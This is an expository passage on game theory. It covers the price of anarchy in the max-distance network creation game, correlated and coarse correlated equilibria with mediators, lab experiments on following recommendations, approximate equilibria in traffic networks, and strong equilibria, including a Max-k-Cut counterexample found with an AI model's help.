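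In the max-distance version, a player cares only about the distance to the furthest player. If each link costs 1, the optimum for a large group is a star, in which each player except the central one buys a link to the central player. The central player's cost is 1 and each of the others has a cost of 1 + 2 = 3, so the total for n players is 3n − 2. Nobody gains by deviating from the star, so the price of stability is 1.

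*The price of anarchy in the max-distance network creation game* (Schlegel, 2026) proves that no constant bounds the price of anarchy in this game. OpenAI's GPT Astra model found the proof, and Schlegel verified it. The proof constructs equilibria in which every player is the same distance R from the player furthest from them. Some players have exactly two links and buy both, and the remaining players buy none.

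A player who buys nothing has cost R. If this player buys up to R links, some player is still far from everyone at the other end of them, because the network is so large and evenly spread. The player's largest distance therefore falls by at most 1, while the links cost at least 1, so the player does not gain. A similar argument rules out gains for the players who already buy links. The table gives the total cost of the three smallest of these equilibria, divided by the total cost of the star.

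| Players | Largest distance R | Total cost relative to the star |
|---|---|---|
| 59,280 | 8 | 3.3 |
| about 120 million | 16 | 6.0 |
| about 1.3 trillion | 32 | 11.3 |

The ratio grows roughly like 2 to the power √(log₂ n), which is faster than log n but slower than any fixed power of n. An earlier upper bound by Mihalák and Schlegel has the same form, so only the constant in the exponent remains uncertain along this sequence.

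These equilibria are only just stable, because a player who buys nothing could buy one link for 1 and shorten their largest distance by 1, which leaves them indifferent. At any lower price they would buy the link, so Schlegel's construction works at a price of 1 but not below it. If the link price is at least 19, the price of anarchy is at most 3. It is also bounded by a constant if the link price falls like a power of 1/n as the group grows.

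Schlegel's construction does not produce equilibria in the original game, in which players add up their distances. It is still an open question whether the price of anarchy in that game is bounded by a constant when the price of a link is proportional to the number of players.

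## What a mediator's recommendations can add

In a Nash equilibrium, the players choose independently. A mediator who privately recommends an action to each player can coordinate their choices, and the total payoff can then be higher than in any Nash equilibrium, even though nobody has to follow the recommendations. The economist Robert Aumann introduced this idea in 1974.

### Aumann's game

Ashlagi and colleagues illustrate the idea with a variant of Aumann's original example. It is a game of chicken with new payoffs.

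| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Straight** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Swerve** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |

In the two pure equilibria, one driver goes straight and the other swerves, for a total of 6. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 1/2, and the expected total is 5. The total is highest, at 8, when both swerve, but either driver could then get 5 instead of 4 by going straight.

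Suppose a mediator picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and tells each driver only what that driver should do. Both drivers know these probabilities, and each assumes the other will obey.

- A driver whose recommendation is to go straight knows that the other driver will swerve. Obeying gives 5 and swerving gives 4.
- A driver whose recommendation is to swerve knows that the other driver is equally likely to swerve or go straight. Obeying gives (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, and going straight gives (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5.

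Neither driver gains by disobeying, so this is a correlated equilibrium. The expected total is (6 + 8 + 6)/3 = 20/3, or about 6.67. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, one in which the recommendations are independent, so a player's own recommendation gives no information about the others'.

The recommendations must be private. If a driver knew that the mediator had told both of them to swerve, that driver would go straight. With public recommendations, the drivers would obey only if every outcome the mediator might announce were a Nash equilibrium, so the expected total could not exceed 6. A traffic light is a public device, because a driver who sees red knows that the other driver sees green. Private recommendations let both drivers swerve some of the time, because a driver told to swerve cannot tell whether the other was told to go straight.

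### The best correlated equilibrium as a linear program

Let a be the probability that only the row driver goes straight, b the probability that only the column driver does, c the probability that both swerve and d the probability that both go straight. When the row driver's recommendation is to go straight, the outcomes with probabilities a and d are still possible. Obeying is at least as good as swerving if 5a + 0d ≥ 4a + 1d, which simplifies to a ≥ d. The other three conditions follow in the same way:

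- row driver, recommendation to swerve: b ≥ c;
- column driver, recommendation to go straight: b ≥ d;
- column driver, recommendation to swerve: a ≥ c.

The best correlated equilibrium maximises 6a + 6b + 8c under these conditions, with probabilities that are non-negative and add up to 1. Because a − c and b − c cannot be negative, adding 2/3 of each cannot lower the total:

6a + 6b + 8c ≤ 6a + 6b + 8c + (2/3)(a − c) + (2/3)(b − c) = (20/3)(a + b + c) ≤ 20/3.

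So no mediator can do better than 20/3. Ashlagi and colleagues prove their general bounds the same way, using linear programming duality to combine the obedience conditions with suitable weights.

For any finite game, the linear program has one variable p(s) for each outcome s. It maximises Σ p(s)W(s), subject to the probabilities being non-negative and adding up to 1, and to one obedience condition for each player i, each recommended strategy sᵢ and each alternative tᵢ:

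Σ p(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) [uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all combinations s₋ᵢ of the other players' strategies. The objective and the conditions are linear in the probabilities. To restrict the search to Nash equilibria, we would also have to require that each p(s) be a product of separate probabilities for each player, and the problem would no longer be linear. As *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) notes, the linear program takes time polynomial in the number of outcomes, though that number grows exponentially with the number of players.

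The mediator needs only a few of those outcomes. *Extreme Equilibria* (Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv, 2026) explains that with n players and at most m strategies each, some best correlated equilibrium uses at most n·m(m − 1) + 1 outcomes. With ten players and two strategies each, that is 21 of the 1,024 outcomes.

### The mediation value and the enforcement value

Ashlagi and colleagues define two ratios for games with non-negative payoffs. The *mediation value* is the total at the best correlated equilibrium divided by the total at the best Nash equilibrium, so it measures how much a mediator can add. The *enforcement value* is the optimal total divided by the total at the best correlated equilibrium, so it measures how much more someone could add by dictating the players' choices. In Aumann's game, the mediation value is (20/3)/6 = 10/9 and the enforcement value is 8/(20/3) = 6/5. Their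 product is the price of stability, 4/3.

The mediation value is at most 4/3 in any game with two players and two strategies each. To show that it can come arbitrarily close to 4/3, Ashlagi and colleagues replace the payoffs of 5 in Aumann's game with x and the payoffs of 4 with x − 1. Each pure equilibrium then has a total payoff of x + 1, and the same mediator achieves a total of 4x/3. The ratio is 10/9 for x = 5 and 1.32 for x = 100, and it approaches 4/3 as x grows. For large x, the total when both drivers swerve is almost twice that of a pure equilibrium, but the mediator can have them both swerve at most a third of the time.

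If one of the two players has a third strategy, or if there is a third player, the mediation value has no upper bound. Mitsche, Saad and Saia (2013), in *The Power of Mediation in an Extended El Farol Game*, give an example in which a very large group of people each decide whether to go to a bar. Staying at home costs 1. In one version, going costs 2.01 if the bar is empty. The cost falls steadily as more people go, reaching 0 at 99%, then rises steeply to 1 when everyone goes. Everyone's cost is 1 in every Nash equilibrium, because if going were cheaper than staying at home, the people at home would go too.

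About 1% of the time, the best mediator tells everyone to stay at home. Otherwise it tells a random 99% of people to go and the rest to stay. People told to go have a cost of 0 instead of 1. People told to stay don't know whether the bar is empty or almost ideally full, and the two are about equally likely. Going would cost them 2.01 if it is empty and 0 if it is almost ideally full, which averages exactly 1, the same as staying, so they have no reason to disobey. The average cost falls from 1 to about 0.02, and the mediation value is about 51. The optimum costs 0.01, about half as much, because it never keeps everyone at home. The mediation value grows without limit as the ideal crowd approaches 100%.

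In a smaller example from Ashlagi and colleagues, three players each choose between two places. The first pays 24 to a player who is there alone, 12 each to two players and nothing to three. The second always pays 8. In the best Nash equilibrium, two players choose the first place and one chooses the second, for a total of 32. A mediator can instead give equal probability to the six outcomes in which the players do not all choose the same place. A player told to choose the first place expects 16 there and 8 at the second. A player told to choose the second expects 8 at either, so neither gains by switching. The expected total is 36, an eighth more than in the best Nash equilibrium.

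The optimum in this example is 40, with one player at the first place and two at the second. Ashlagi and colleagues prove that in games like this, with two places whose payoffs fall linearly with the number of users, the mediation value is at most about 1.62 for any number of players. If the payoffs need not fall linearly, the mediation value has no upper bound, even with three players and two places.

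In road games with a limited number of drivers and linear travel times, a mediator does not noticeably improve the worst case. Mitsche and colleagues cite results of Christodoulou and Koutsoupias that imply an enforcement value of at least 1.577 for these games. The price of stability for pure equilibria is at most about 1.577.

### Equilibria in which several players randomise

Rudov and colleagues proved that if three or more players randomise in a Nash equilibrium, some correlated equilibrium almost always has a higher total. The exceptions are games whose payoffs happen to satisfy certain exact equations.

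Suppose that n players each mix two strategies. All 2ⁿ outcomes have positive probability, and these probabilities need only satisfy 2n obedience conditions and add up to 1. With three players, that makes 8 probabilities and 7 conditions. The mediator can therefore shift some probability between outcomes, or make the opposite shift, without violating any condition. One of the two shifts raises the total payoff unless both leave it unchanged.

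The theorem doesn't imply that a mediator can beat the best Nash equilibrium, because the better correlated equilibrium may itself be a Nash equilibrium in which fewer players randomise. A mediator can also lower the total. If the mediator in Aumann's game replaces the outcome in which both swerve with the crash, all four obedience conditions still hold, but the total is (6 + 6 + 0)/3 = 4, which is less than in any Nash equilibrium. Mitsche and colleagues cite a proof that in larger games, the worst correlated equilibrium can be worse than the worst Nash equilibrium by an arbitrarily large factor.

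### Why a mediator cannot help in the prisoner's dilemma

A player in the prisoner's dilemma does better by defecting, whatever the other player does, so no information about the other player can make cooperation worthwhile. A mediator can therefore only recommend defection. The mediation value is 1, and the enforcement value is 3, the same as the price of stability.

In Aumann's game, by contrast, each driver's best choice depends on what the other does, so a mediator can influence one driver by changing how likely the other is to go straight. Ashlagi and colleagues use a family of prisoner's dilemmas to prove that the enforcement value has no upper bound, even with two players and two strategies each. They prove the same for three-player games in which no player has a strategy that is best whatever the others do.

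### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, players decide before they see their recommendations whether to follow them. The alternative is to commit to one fixed strategy. For each player i and each fixed strategy tᵢ, the condition is

Σ p(s) [uᵢ(s) − uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all outcomes. This adds up the obedience conditions for all of player i's recommendations, so a player's loss from following one recommendation can be offset by a gain from another. Every correlated equilibrium is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, but not the other way round.

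Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria coincide when each player has only two strategies, as *Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibrium* (2013) notes. For instance, a driver who commits to going straight departs from the recommendations only when told to swerve, so the driver gains by committing exactly when the driver would gain by disobeying a recommendation to swerve. Coarse correlation therefore adds nothing in Aumann's game or in the prisoner's dilemma.

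With a third strategy, it can raise the total by any factor. The table shows an example from *Computing Optimal Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Sequential Games* (Celli, Coniglio and Gatti, 2019), with the paper's parameter k set to 9.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 9, 0 | −81, 0 | −81, 1 |
| **B** | −81, 0 | 1, 0 | −81, −1 |

Suppose the mediator recommends A to both players or B to both, each with probability 1/2. The expected total is 5. If the column player commits to C, they get 1 or −1 with equal probability, which averages 0, the same as following the recommendations. The row player would lose heavily by committing to either strategy, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

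It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a column player told to choose A knows that the row player will also choose A, and gets 1 instead of 0 by switching to C. To prevent this, the mediator would have to recommend B to the row player and A to the column player at least as often as A to both, and the row player loses 81 in that outcome. In the best correlated equilibrium, both players always choose B, for a total of 1. For general k, the best coarse correlated equilibrium totals (k + 1)/2, and the best correlated equilibrium still totals 1.

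Moulin, Ray and Sen Gupta (2014), in *Improving Nash by coarse correlation*, found the same advantage in a class of two-player games that includes forms of Cournot competition and public goods provision. These games have a concave potential function, which curves downwards in every direction, and their only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium. An ordinary mediator therefore cannot improve on the Nash equilibrium, but coarse correlation can. They also show that the best coarse correlated equilibrium needs to randomise over only two outcomes.

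For example, suppose two firms choose quantities x₁ and x₂, and firm 1's profit is x₁(8 − 2x₁ − 3x₂), with the same formula for firm 2. In the Nash equilibrium each produces 8/7, and the total profit is about 5.2. The highest possible total is 8, reached when one firm produces 2 and the other nothing. If a coin toss decides which firm produces, each expects 4. If one firm commits to a fixed quantity x while its rival follows the coin toss, the rival produces 1 on average, so the firm expects x(5 − 2x), which is at most 3.125. Both firms therefore prefer to accept the coin toss in advance, and doing so achieves the optimum. But once the coin has landed, the losing firm could make a profit of 0.5 by producing 1/2. The arrangement works only if the firms can bind themselves, such as by letting the mediator choose the quantities for them.

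### Do people follow recommendations?

Following a recommendation is a best response only if the others follow theirs. Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended play and correlated equilibria*, tested whether people follow recommendations in a game of chicken. Players got 39 each if both swerved and 3 each if neither did. If only one swerved, that player got 9 and the other got 48. With probability 1/4 the mediator told both players to swerve, and otherwise it told only one to. If both obeyed, each would get about 31 on average, compared with 21 in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

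*Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010) reports that subjects followed about 80% of the recommendations. They earned more than in the mixed equilibrium but less than they would have if everyone had always obeyed. A player told to swerve expected exactly 21 from either action, so even slight doubt that the other player would obey could change the choice. Cason and Sharma found that subjects obeyed more often when they played against computers that always obeyed. They concluded that subjects disobeyed because they were unsure what other people would do, not because they cared about the other player's payoff.

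When a mediator's recommendations lead to higher payoffs than Nash equilibrium, people may follow them because it is in their interest or simply because they like high payoffs. To separate these motives, Duffy and Feltovich also tested a correlated equilibrium with low payoffs, and recommendations with high payoffs that were not an equilibrium. Their 192 subjects played chicken for 40 rounds against changing opponents, with recommendations in half of the rounds. Players got 7 each if both swerved and 0 each if neither did. If only one swerved, that player got 3 and the other got 9. The experimenters announced the probabilities of the recommendations and told the subjects that they did not have to follow them.

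| Recommendations | Both swerve | One swerves | Neither swerves | Payoff if all obey | Share followed | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good equilibrium | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 6.33 | 73% | 5.44 |
| Coin toss between the pure equilibria | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6.00 | 67% | 5.65 |
| Bad equilibrium | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.80 | 54% | 5.18 |
| Not an equilibrium | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 6.80 | 60% | 5.35 |
| None | – | – | – | – | – | 5.39 |

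Players who ignored the recommendations and played the mixed equilibrium would have matched them about half the time, or 58% of the time when the recommendations were not an equilibrium. Subjects followed the recommendations clearly more often than this only with the good equilibrium and the coin toss. When the recommendations were not an equilibrium, a player told to swerve could expect a payoff of 6.6 from swerving and 8 from going straight, and by the last five rounds subjects followed barely half of the recommendations. So subjects were not simply obeying the experimenters, but they were also reluctant to follow a correlated equilibrium that made them worse off than the Nash equilibria.

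The good recommendations changed behaviour more than they changed payoffs. Both players in a pair obeyed only 53% of the time. The coin toss, which is worse in theory, gave the highest average payoff, but none of the differences between the four kinds of recommendation were statistically significant.

*Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices* (Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2024) compares these two methods in a version of chicken where both give each player 14 if everyone obeys. Subjects followed 78% of the recommendations from the coin toss and 72% of those from the private mediator, a difference that was not statistically significant. But they obeyed recommendations to swerve significantly more often with the coin toss (88%) than with the private mediator (75%). After the coin toss, a player told to swerve knows that the other will go straight, and loses 9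 by disobeying. With the private mediator, the player is unsure what the other will do. This uncertainty allows the mediator to recommend the optimum, but it also reduces the expected loss from disobeying to 3.

In *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light*, Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues (2024) had people act as the mediator instead. Subjects chose the probabilities of the recommendations given to robot players, which followed a recommendation only when it was in their interest. Subjects earned money only if the robots followed every recommendation, and they earned more when the worse-off robot's payoff was higher. They had five attempts at each game.

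In two versions of chicken, 93% and 96% of subjects found some correlated equilibrium, but only 18% and 30% found the best one. In the prisoner's dilemma, 37% found the solution, which is always to recommend defection. Many of the others kept recommending mutual cooperation, even though the robots always did better by defecting.

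## Looser and stricter demands for stability

Equilibrium can be too strict a demand, because people may not notice a tiny gain from deviating or may not think it worth the trouble. It can also be too weak, because it only rules out gains from deviating alone, and players may deviate together.

### The exploitability-welfare frontier

The exploitability of an outcome is the most any single player could gain by deviating alone. Liu and colleagues define the *exploitability-welfare frontier* as the highest total payoff possible when exploitability is at most ε. Players decide whether to follow a mediator's recommendations before seeing them, so at ε = 0 the frontier is the total payoff at the best coarse correlated equilibrium.

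In the prisoner's dilemma, let c be the probability that both players cooperate and q the probability that exactly one does. Each player should be the lone cooperator equally often, because uneven chances would only raise the larger of the two players' gains. A player who commits to defecting gains 0.4 whenever both would have cooperated, and 0.2 whenever that player would have cooperated alone. The exploitability and the total payoff are therefore

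ε = 0.4c + 0.1q and W = 0.4 + 0.8c + 0.6q.

Lone cooperation adds 6 to the total per unit of exploitability (0.6/0.1), compared with 2 for mutual cooperation (0.8/0.4). For a small tolerance ε, the best plan therefore replaces mutual defection with lone cooperation, until q reaches 1 at ε = 0.1. After that, the total can rise only if mutual cooperation replaces lone cooperation, which adds 0.2 to the total and 0.3 to the exploitability.

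| Tolerance ε | Best plan | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both defect | 0.4 |
| 0.05 | Half the time both defect, otherwise a coin toss decides who cooperates | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | A coin toss decides who cooperates | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | Half the time both cooperate, otherwise a coin toss decides who does | 1.1 |
| 0.4 | Both cooperate | 1.2 |

As the tolerance rises, the best total payoff increases linearly from 0.4 to 1.0, then linearly but more slowly from 1.0 to 1.2. It reaches 1.0, three quarters of the full improvement, at a quarter of the tolerance that mutual cooperation needs.

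These totals depend on the mediator. If the players had to randomise independently, their total at ε = 0.1 would be at most about 0.79, reached when each cooperates with probability 0.37. A mediator can therefore raise the total in the prisoner's dilemma when players tolerate a small gain from deviating, though not when they tolerate none. The players must also accept the plan before the coin lands, because a player who already knows that they have to cooperate alone would gain 0.2 by defecting, not 0.1.

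### The shape and slope of the frontier

The frontier is concave in every game, so its slope never increases. If a fair coin decides which of two plans the mediator uses, the expected total is the average of the two plans' totals. A player's gain from any fixed deviation is also the average of the gains under the two plans, so the exploitability is at most the average of the two exploitabilities. The frontier therefore never lies below a straight line between two of its points. It consists of straight segments because the best plan solves a linear program.

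The slope is the extra total payoff per extra unit of tolerance. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 6 at first, then 2/3, and 0 once both players cooperate. It is 0 from the start if the optimum is already an equilibrium. It can be arbitrarily steep, as a variant of the prisoner's dilemma from Liu and colleagues illustrates. Suppose a lone cooperator gets 0.19 instead of 0. Mutual defection is still the only equilibrium, with a total of 0.4. If only one player cooperates, the total is 1.19 and the cooperator could gain only 0.01 by defecting, so a tolerance of 0.01 is enough to almost triple the total.

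Liu and colleagues also use a version of Pigou's network with three drivers. The slow road gives each driver on it a payoff of 0.25. The fast road gives 1 to a lone driver, 0.5 each to two drivers and nothing to three. The best Nash equilibrium has two drivers on the fast road, for a total of 1.25, and the optimum has one, for a total of 1.5. With no tolerance for exploitability, a mediator can reach a total of about 1.33 by sending one random driver to the fast road a third of the time and two otherwise. Always sending one random driver reaches the optimum but has an exploitability of 1/6. The frontier between these two points has a slope of 1, so a given tolerance raises the total much less here than in the prisoner's dilemma.

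Concavity also gives a guarantee for games with payoffs between 0 and 1. The frontier is at least 0 at ε = 0, and it reaches the optimum at ε = 1, where every plan is acceptable. Because the frontier is concave, it never lies below the straight line from 0 to the optimum, so a tolerance of ε allows at least a share ε of the optimal total. *Approximate Nash Equilibria with Near Optimal Social Welfare*, by Czumaj, Fasoulakis and Jurdzinski, proves a weaker guarantee of (1 − √(1 − ε))² for two players who randomise independently. At ε = 0.1, the guaranteed shares are 10% and 0.26%. Both are far below the 83% that the coin toss achieves in the prisoner's dilemma, because they must hold even in the worst game.

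### Tolerance as a share of the payoff

Tolerance can also be measured as a percentage. Anshelevich and Sekar (2018), in *Approximate Equilibrium and Incentivizing Social Coordination*, call an outcome an α-approximate equilibrium if no player can multiply their payoff by more than α by deviating. They interpret the factor as a switching cost, or as inertia that keeps players from moving unless the benefit is large enough.

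Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat each choose one of three cafés. Ann gets 1.41 (the square root of 2) at the first and 1 at the second, Bob gets 1.41 at the second and 1 at the third, and Cat gets 1.41 at the third and 1 at the first. Ann also gets an extra 1 for being with Bob, Bob for being with Cat, and Cat for being with Ann. Each does best at their favourite café, unless the friend they want to be with is at that friend's favourite, in which case they do best to join the friend. If Ann is at her favourite, Cat should join her, so Bob should go to his favourite, but then Ann should join Bob. If Ann is not at her favourite, Cat should go to hers, so Bob should join Cat, but then Ann should go to her favourite. So there is no pure equilibrium.

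The total is highest, at 5.41, if all three meet at the first café. Only Bob could gain by leaving, which would raise his payoff from 1 to 1.41. The optimum is therefore stable if people move only when doing so would multiply their payoff by more than 1.41. Anshelevich and Sekar prove that games of this kind with three strategies always have a stable outcome at this threshold, and that a threshold of 1.62 is enough for any number of strategies. Their algorithm also finds a stable outcome with at least half of the optimal total at a threshold of 2, and at least 35% at 1.62, if partners split the benefit of being together equally.

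### Drivers who accept slightly slower routes

Cheng and Jiang study the same kind of tolerance in road traffic with very many drivers. Drivers may lack accurate estimates of travel times, prefer a familiar route, or follow a navigation app if its route is nearly the fastest. In an approximate equilibrium, each driver's route takes at most 1 + ε times as long as the fastest route available.

If ten copies of Pigou's two-road network are joined end to end, everyone in equilibrium takes the variable road every time, and the trip takes 10 hours. If instead a different tenth of the drivers takes the fixed road in each network, each variable road carries 90% of the drivers and takes 0.9 hours. Every driver then spends 9 × 0.9 + 1 = 9.1 hours, 9% less than in equilibrium. The fastest route is to take the variable road every time, which takes 9 hours, so each driver's route is only about 1.1% slower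 than the fastest.

In a single Pigou network, the fixed road takes 1 hour when the variable road takes 0.9 hours, so a driver on the fixed road travels 11% longer. In the chain, each driver takes the fixed road in only one network out of ten, so the extra time is a much smaller share of the trip.

The largest possible saving is roughly the square root of the tolerance. Suppose latencies are affine, the equilibrium trip takes 1 hour, and rerouting cuts the travel time on the equilibrium routes by a fraction θ. In the chain, θ is 0.1.

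- To speed up a road by a share θ, at least a share θ of its traffic has to leave.
- The drivers who leave use alternatives that were no faster than the original roads in equilibrium, so the alternatives are now slower than those roads by at least θ.
- A share θ of the driving therefore takes θ longer, which adds θ² to the average trip. The saving is θ − θ².
- The fastest route takes 1 − θ, so drivers have to accept a delay of θ²/(1 − θ).

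For θ = 0.1, the saving is 9% and the delay is 0.01/0.9, or 1.1%, as in the chain. When θ is small, the tolerance is about θ², so the saving is about the square root of the tolerance. Cheng and Jiang prove that no network with affine latencies can do better. The table shows the exact limits.

| Tolerance | Largest saving with parallel roads only | Largest saving in any network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.0% |
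| 1% | 1.0% | 8.6% |
| 10% | 8.3% | 19.7% |
| 50% | 22.2% | 25.0% |

For affine latencies, the saving cannot exceed 25%, because the price of anarchy is at most 4/3. For polynomial latencies of degree d, the largest saving for a small tolerance ε is about √(dε). With degree 4, a tolerance of 1% allows a saving of up to 17%.

Tolerance can also make traffic worse. With affine latencies, drivers who accept routes 1% slower than the fastest can end up with a total travel time 11% higher than in equilibrium. The saving therefore requires a navigation service or a planner to choose among the routes that drivers will accept.

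### Why some road networks gain less

A network is *series-parallel* if one can build it from single roads by repeatedly joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. Pigou's network and the chain are series-parallel, but Braess's network with its link is not. Cheng and Jiang prove that if no route in a series-parallel network has more than h roads, the largest saving for small tolerances is about hε, regardless of the degree of the latencies. The total travel time can rise by at most ε.

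When the tolerance is very small, the chain with ten roads on every route can save about ten times the tolerance. If drivers accept a delay of only 0.1%, it saves at most about 1%, and saving 3% would take a chain of about 32 networks. The savings follow the square-root law only if the chain gets longer as the tolerance shrinks.

If all the drivers switch to other routes, then wherever a series-parallel network divides into side-by-side parts, at least one part must carry at least as much traffic as it did in equilibrium. Repeating this argument within each such part leads to single roads that drivers use and that are no faster than before. A faster alternative to one of these roads can save at most a share ε of the trip, since otherwise the drivers on it would switch. A trip has at most h roads, so the fastest route can improve by at most about hε, which is the linear limit.

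This argument fails in networks like Braess's, where links let drivers cross from one route to another. Cheng and Jiang construct a larger version in which no route has more than three roads. In equilibrium, drivers split evenly over ten routes, each with a congested road at the start, a free link and a congested road at the end. If they spread over eleven routes, many of which cross between the original ten and each of which uses one uncongested road, the traffic on every congested road falls from 1/10 to 1/11. No route then has roads that all carry at least as much traffic as before. Every trip takes 8.3% less time and is only 0.9% slower than the fastest route. With the same tolerance and at most three roads per route, a series-parallel network could save at most 2.6%.

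### How tempting it is to leave the optimum

*From Nash Equilibrium to Social Optimum and vice versa* (Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues, 2023) measures how much tolerance the optimum itself would need in *mean-field games*, which have so many identical players that each has a negligible effect on the rest. It defines the *price of instability* as the cost to a player who follows the plan that minimises the average cost, minus the lowest cost that this player could achieve by deviating alone.

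For example, the average trip in Pigou's network takes 45 minutes at the optimum. A driver who always takes the variable road needs only 30 minutes, so the price of instability is 15 minutes.

Carmona and colleagues show that the price of instability is zero only if small changes in what the players do have no net effect on the others' costs, which is rare. They also point out that the price of instability can be close to zero while the price of anarchy is arbitrarily large. In Pigou's network with latency x¹⁰⁰, a single driver who leaves the optimum saves less than 3 minutes on average, but if every driver does so, the average trip takes an hour instead of about 3.3 minutes.

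### Groups that deviate together

Aumann introduced a stricter demand in *Acceptable Points in General Cooperative n-Person Games* (1959, reprinted in 2025). An outcome is a *strong equilibrium* if no group of players can all gain by changing strategies together while everyone else keeps theirs. Every strong equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, because a group can consist of one player. Aumann mentions in *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (1960) that the earlier work applied the concept to games that the same players repeat many times.

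Requiring an equilibrium to be strong can rule out a bad Nash equilibrium. In the *stag hunt*, two hunters get 1 each if both hunt stag and 0.5 each if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the one who hunts hares gets 0.8 and the other gets 0.1. Both hunting stag and both hunting hares are Nash equilibria, but only the first is strong, because two hare hunters would both gain by switching to stag together.

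A strong equilibrium need not be the optimum, however. In the first version of chicken, one driver going straight while the other swerves is a strong equilibrium, because any other outcome gives the first driver a lower payoff. Its total payoff is 9, compared with 12 at the optimum.

This changes if the members of a group can share their gains. The driver who goes straight could then agree to swerve in return for a payment of 2. Both would get 6 before the payment, then 8 and 4 after it, instead of 7 and 2. A *sum-strong* equilibrium is an outcome in which no group can raise its combined payoff by deviating together. It must be an optimum, because otherwise the group of all players could raise its combined payoff, W, by moving to one. A sum-strong equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, so it can exist only in games where the price of stability is 1.

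The prisoner's dilemma has neither a strong equilibrium nor a sum-strong one. Mutual defection is its only Nash equilibrium, and both players would gain 0.4 by switching to cooperation together. Liu and colleagues note that this remains true with a mediator, who can only recommend defection.

Players who agree to cooperate might not be able to trust each other to do it. In 1987 Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston therefore proposed the *coalition-proof* equilibrium, which has to withstand only those joint deviations that are themselves stable. Mutual defection is coalition-proof, because a joint switch to cooperation would not last. But Liu and colleagues prove that some three-player games have no coalition-proof equilibrium, even with a mediator.

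### An optimum that sixteen players want to leave

In the Max-k-Cut game, each player chooses one of k colours and gets 1 for each neighbour with a different colour. No single player can gain by deviating from an optimum. Until 2026 it was an open question whether a group of players could all gain by deviating together when all connections count equally.

There was some evidence that no group of players could gain by leaving an optimum. With two colours, every optimum is a strong equilibrium. For more colours, Carosi and colleagues proved in 2019 that no group of up to five players can gain this way, and Garuglieri and colleagues raised the limit to seven in 2024. Gogoi then found a counterexample for every number of colours from three upwards, in dialogue with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model.

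With three colours, the counterexample has 91 players. Sixteen of them deviate together, and the other 75 keep their colours. The 75 form three single-colour sets of 25, and each of these players is connected to everyone in the other two sets. The sixteen form four teams of four.

| Team | Colour before | Colour after | Payoff before | Payoff after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 13 | 14 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 14 | 15 |
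| C | 3 | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 12 | 13 |

Each player in team A has 17 neighbours. Before the deviation, the player has the same colour as its four neighbours in team D, so it gets 13. Afterwards, it has the same colour as none of its neighbours among the sixteen but three among the 75 others, so it gets 14.

No team wants to move first. A player in team A who switched to colour 3 alone would share that colour with a neighbour in team C and three of the others, which is no better than before. So team A needs team C to leave colour 3, teams C and D need team B to leave colour 2, and team B needs teams A and D to leave colour 1. If all four move at once, each player gains 1.

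The sixteen gain 16 together and the other players lose 16, so W stays the same and the new outcome is also an optimum. A group can gain without raising W because a connection between two members counts in both of their payoffs. Gogoi shows that whenever a group changes colours,

increase in pairs with different colours = total gain of the group − fall in conflicts within the group,

where a conflict is a connection between two players with the same colour. At an optimum the left side cannot be positive, so the group has to remove at least as many internal conflicts as its members gain in total. The sixteen players have exactly 16 internal conflicts, all between teams A and D, and their deviation removes them all. A single player has no internal conflicts, which is why no one can gain alone.

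The proof that the starting outcome is an optimum relies on the 75 other players. The starting outcome has 24 conflicts in the whole network. In any outcome with fewer, the three sets of 25 must still have three different colours, because otherwise there would be at least 25 conflicts among them. With those colours fixed, Gogoi checks every way of colouring the sixteen and always finds at least 24 conflicts.

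It is still an open question whether every Max-k-Cut game with equal connections has an optimum that is a strong equilibrium, or has any strong equilibrium at all.

### The smallest average gain for any group

Since strong equilibria often do not exist, Liu and colleagues look for the plan that comes closest to satisfying every group. For each group and each joint deviation, they calculate the average gain per member. The *minimum average-strong equilibrium* is the distribution over outcomes that minimises the largest of these averages. It always exists, because the largest average changes continuously with the probabilities. They use the average because they assume group members can share their gains, and because it makes groups of different sizes comparable.

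In the prisoner's dilemma, a group can be either player alone or both together. The pair's best joint deviation is always to mutual cooperation, so their average gain is (1.2 − W)/2.

| Plan | Largest gain for one player | Average gain for both together | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The same player always cooperates alone | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| A coin toss decides who cooperates | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
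| Both cooperate | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The coin toss is the solution, with a total payoff of 1.0, and the frontier shows that no plan does better. In any plan where no player could gain as much as 0.1 by acting alone, the total would be below 1.0, and the two players could gain more than 0.1 each on average by acting together.

In the game with strategies A, B and C, the solution is a compromise between the optimum and the best equilibrium, in which the mediator recommends A to both players with probability 2/3 and B to both with probability 1/3. A player who commits to B gains 1 whenever both would have played A, or 2/3 on average. If both commit to A, each gains 2 whenever they would have played B, also 2/3 on average. The expected total payoff is 8.67, compared with 10 at the optimum and 6 at the best equilibrium.

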